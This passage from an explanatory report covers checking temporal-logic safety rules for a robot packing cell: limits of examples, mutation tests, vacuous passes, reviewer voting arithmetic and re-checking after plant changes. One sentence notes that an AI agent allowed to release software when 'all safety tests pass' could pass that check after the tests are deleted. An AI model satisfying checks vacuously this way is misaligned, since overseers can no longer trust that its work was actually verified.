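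A rule can pass every example and still be wrong. Ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) proved in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* that for most fragments of LTL, no finite set of finite traces can single out one formula. Suppose the rule is that a warning horn eventually sounds. A trace in which it sounds at step 1,000 rules out a deadline of 500 steps but not one of 2,000. Some longer deadline will fit all the traces, however many the supervisor writes.

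Examples are much more powerful when the formula's size is limited. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes software that lists every formula up to a given size that fits the traces so far. Like PICK, it then asks about traces on which the formulas disagree, but a single answer is enough to eliminate a formula. In tests with 36 target formulas, the software identified every target when it compared all the candidates. After ten initial traces, it needed only about six more on average, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. But as in Mendoza and colleagues' test, the "user" was a program that never made a mistake.

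A reviewer with less time can check whether one trace that violates the formula also violates the author's intent. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes such a test for formulas that software had generated from a driving code, with two of the paper's authors assigned to each section. The formula is wrong if it forbids a trace that the driving code allows, but even if both forbid that trace, the formula may be wrong about others.

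#### Searching for harmful behavior

One participant in Hurley and colleagues' experiment found a good way to check a rule, which was to look for a plan that fails instead of the usual plan that works. "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged," the participant wrote. If the rule left no way to get tagged, the participant still had to check whether the robot could fail to reach the target in time. The supervisor at the packing cell could use the same method by imagining that the arm is trying to hit somebody and may do anything the rule doesn't forbid.

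Nobody has tested whether teaching people this tactic improves their accuracy. Hurley and colleagues suggest trying it, and also having software show reviewers behavior that barely satisfies a rule.

Software can already do part of the search by changing correct examples into incorrect ones and testing whether the specification rejects them. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The automated check exposed the gap by replacing the right answer with a wrong one, which the specification still accepted. Across the full evaluation, such checks found five faulty specifications or labels that people had missed.

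The same method works on the packing-cell rule. Suppose a trace starts with the cell empty, and somebody then enters while the arm is slow. The early formula s U ¬p accepts this trace and still accepts it when the arm's speed is changed to fast, so the formula does not protect the visitor.

Human reviewers still catch errors that software misses. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) checked specifications for 300 programming problems in two ways. A reviewer experienced in the specification language compared each specification with the original problem and recorded an error only when a test case exposed it. Separately, software tried to prove that the readable and executable versions of each specification always agreed.

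| How the error came to light | Specification errors |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 9 |
| Both methods | 3 |
| Attempted proof only | 2 |

In the nine cases that only the reviewer caught, the proof succeeded because both versions contained the same misunderstanding. One of the two errors the reviewer missed was a bracketing mistake. The formula seemed to read correctly but rejected every possible answer.

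Wang and colleagues also had experts review 100 specifications that a language model had written and automatic checks had accepted. Ten were wrong, and each of these omitted a limit on the program's inputs. A robot's specification would have the equivalent error if it omitted an assumption about the robot's surroundings. Two reviewers both checked 20 of the 100 specifications and agreed on every one. These results are more encouraging than those of the STL experiments, probably because the reviewers had relevant experience and a written problem to compare each specification with. But nobody knows how many errors both the reviewers and the automatic checks missed.

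### Rules that pass for the wrong reason

The rule G(p → s) requires the arm to be slow whenever a person is in the cell. If an engineer verifies the software in a simulation but forgets to include people, the rule holds in every run, even if the arm never slows down, because p is never true. Specialists call this a vacuous pass. *LASA* (2025), a paper on AI-generated rules for checking the security of computer chips, makes the general point that "always, if p then eventually q" is true of any system in which p never happens.

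*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a 2001 report by Beer and colleagues that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design. In the experience of Beer's team, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment.

A program can detect a vacuous pass by replacing part of the formula and checking whether the result changes. Replacing s with a condition that is never true turns G(p → s) into "nobody is ever in the cell." If the simulation also satisfies that formula, the original pass is no evidence about the arm's speed.

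Some rules are trivial whatever the machine does. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalize this requirement: at some time in the first 30 seconds, a car's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One person with a background in formal logic wrote

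F[0,30] (v > 100 → G[0,20] v > 100),

where v is the speed and the numbers in brackets are time limits in seconds. A parked car satisfies this formula. Its speed is not over 100, so the "if" part is false and the whole "if–then" statement is true. In fact, every possible journey satisfies it:

- If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the statement is true at that moment, which is all that F requires.
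- If the speed is over 100 for the entire 30 seconds, it is over 100 for the first 20, so the statement is true at the start.

Replacing the arrow with "and" corrects the formula. Dokhanchi and colleagues built software that warns the author when a rule is always true, can never be true or contains a part that has no effect. The software needs no model of the machine, so an author can run it as soon as they have written the rule. A further check uses recordings of the system to find tests that passed trivially, such as a day of trials in which nobody entered the cell.

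These warnings can also waste time. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that the people verifying a system do not consider every vacuous pass a problem. For example, a company might use the same rules in all its cells, so that a rule about a second gate is trivially true in any cell with only one. An engineer can dismiss the resulting warning in a few seconds, but may become careless after dismissing 50.

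Vacuity checks are now standard in commercial verification tools. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), nothing equivalent exists for the handwritten checks that developers place on AI agents. If a developer lets an agent release software only when "all safety tests pass", the agent could satisfy the check even after someone deletes the tests.

### Adding reviewers

Both Lincoln Laboratory teams suggest looking outside formal methods for people who are good at finding loopholes. Siu and colleagues mention auditors and quality-assurance staff, and Hurley and colleagues mention lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. This is plausible, because such people look for ways to break the spirit of a rule while keeping to its letter. But neither team tested the suggestion, and no experiment here compares reviewers from one discipline with a mixed group.

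A simple calculation shows what extra reviewers could add. Suppose three people judge a rule independently and each is right 65% of the time, as in the second STL experiment. A majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72

A majority vote of three reviewers raises accuracy from 65% to about 72%, a small gain for three times the work. It helps even less if the reviewers share a tendency to approve. The table uses invented reviewers who are each right 65% of the time on an equal mix of good and faulty rules, but who differ in how readily they approve. Each cell shows the share of good rules approved, then the share of faulty rules caught.

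| Tendency to approve | One reviewer | Majority of three | Any one of three can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65%, 65% | 72%, 72% | 27%, 96% |
| Moderate | 80%, 50% | 90%, 50% | 51%, 88% |
| Strong | 90%, 40% | 97%, 35% | 73%, 78% |

When reviewers strongly tend to approve rules, a majority vote catches fewer faulty rules than a single reviewer would. Overall accuracy rises only from 65% to 66%, entirely because the group approves more of the good rules.

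For safety constraints, it would be better to let any reviewer block a rule until someone answers the objection. This catches far more faulty rules but also delays many good ones, so a reviewer should have to provide a trace that obeys the rule yet causes harm. Others can then check the trace instead of voting on an opinion.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all three believe that "until" covers people who arrive later, they will approve the same faulty formula, and a fourth reviewer with the same training won't help. This is the main argument for including a reviewer from another discipline, though the benefit is unmeasured. Reviewers should also write down their judgments before they meet, so that the most confident person does not influence the rest.

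### Re-checking after a change

An approved constraint can become wrong without anyone editing it. Changes after commissioning were the primary cause of a fifth of the incidents in HSE's analysis. The part of the original argument that a change affects determines what needs re-checking.

| Change at the packing cell | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New control software | The software follows the specification | Verification |
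| Somebody edits the formula | The formula matches the intent | The saved traces and the search for harmful behavior |
| A different scanner | The scanner reads "occupied" whenever somebody is inside | A physical test and the check for trivial passes |
| A longer gripper | The arm cannot reach the fence | The hazard list, then the whole review |
| Cleaners start working inside the cell | Everyone inside knows how the arm moves | The search for harmful behavior, with a cleaner present |

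Saved traces reduce some of this work. Lahiri notes that the tests programmers approved in the 15-participant study remained available for re-checking the code after later changes. Engineers could use the supervisor's traces to re-check a formula in the same way. An engineer who later simplifies the rule will immediately see the mistake if the new version accepts the trace in which the arm speeds up beside Ben.

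Saved traces cannot reveal a change in the plant. Suppose the new scanner sends the word "present" instead of "occupied". The rule requires the arm to be slow while the scanner reads "occupied", which now never happens, so the arm no longer slows down for anyone. The formula hasn't changed, so it still gives the right verdict on every saved trace, and verification succeeds because the software still satisfies it.

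Dokhanchi and colleagues' check on recorded behavior could catch this if an engineer ran it on new recordings from the cell, because every recording would pass trivially. A person could also walk up to the gate, with the arm's movement restricted, and see whether the low-speed command appears. Neither check is difficult, but somebody has to know it is needed. The fitter who replaces the scanner may never have heard of the formula, so the list of assumptions should be in the scanner's maintenance instructions as well as in the safety file.
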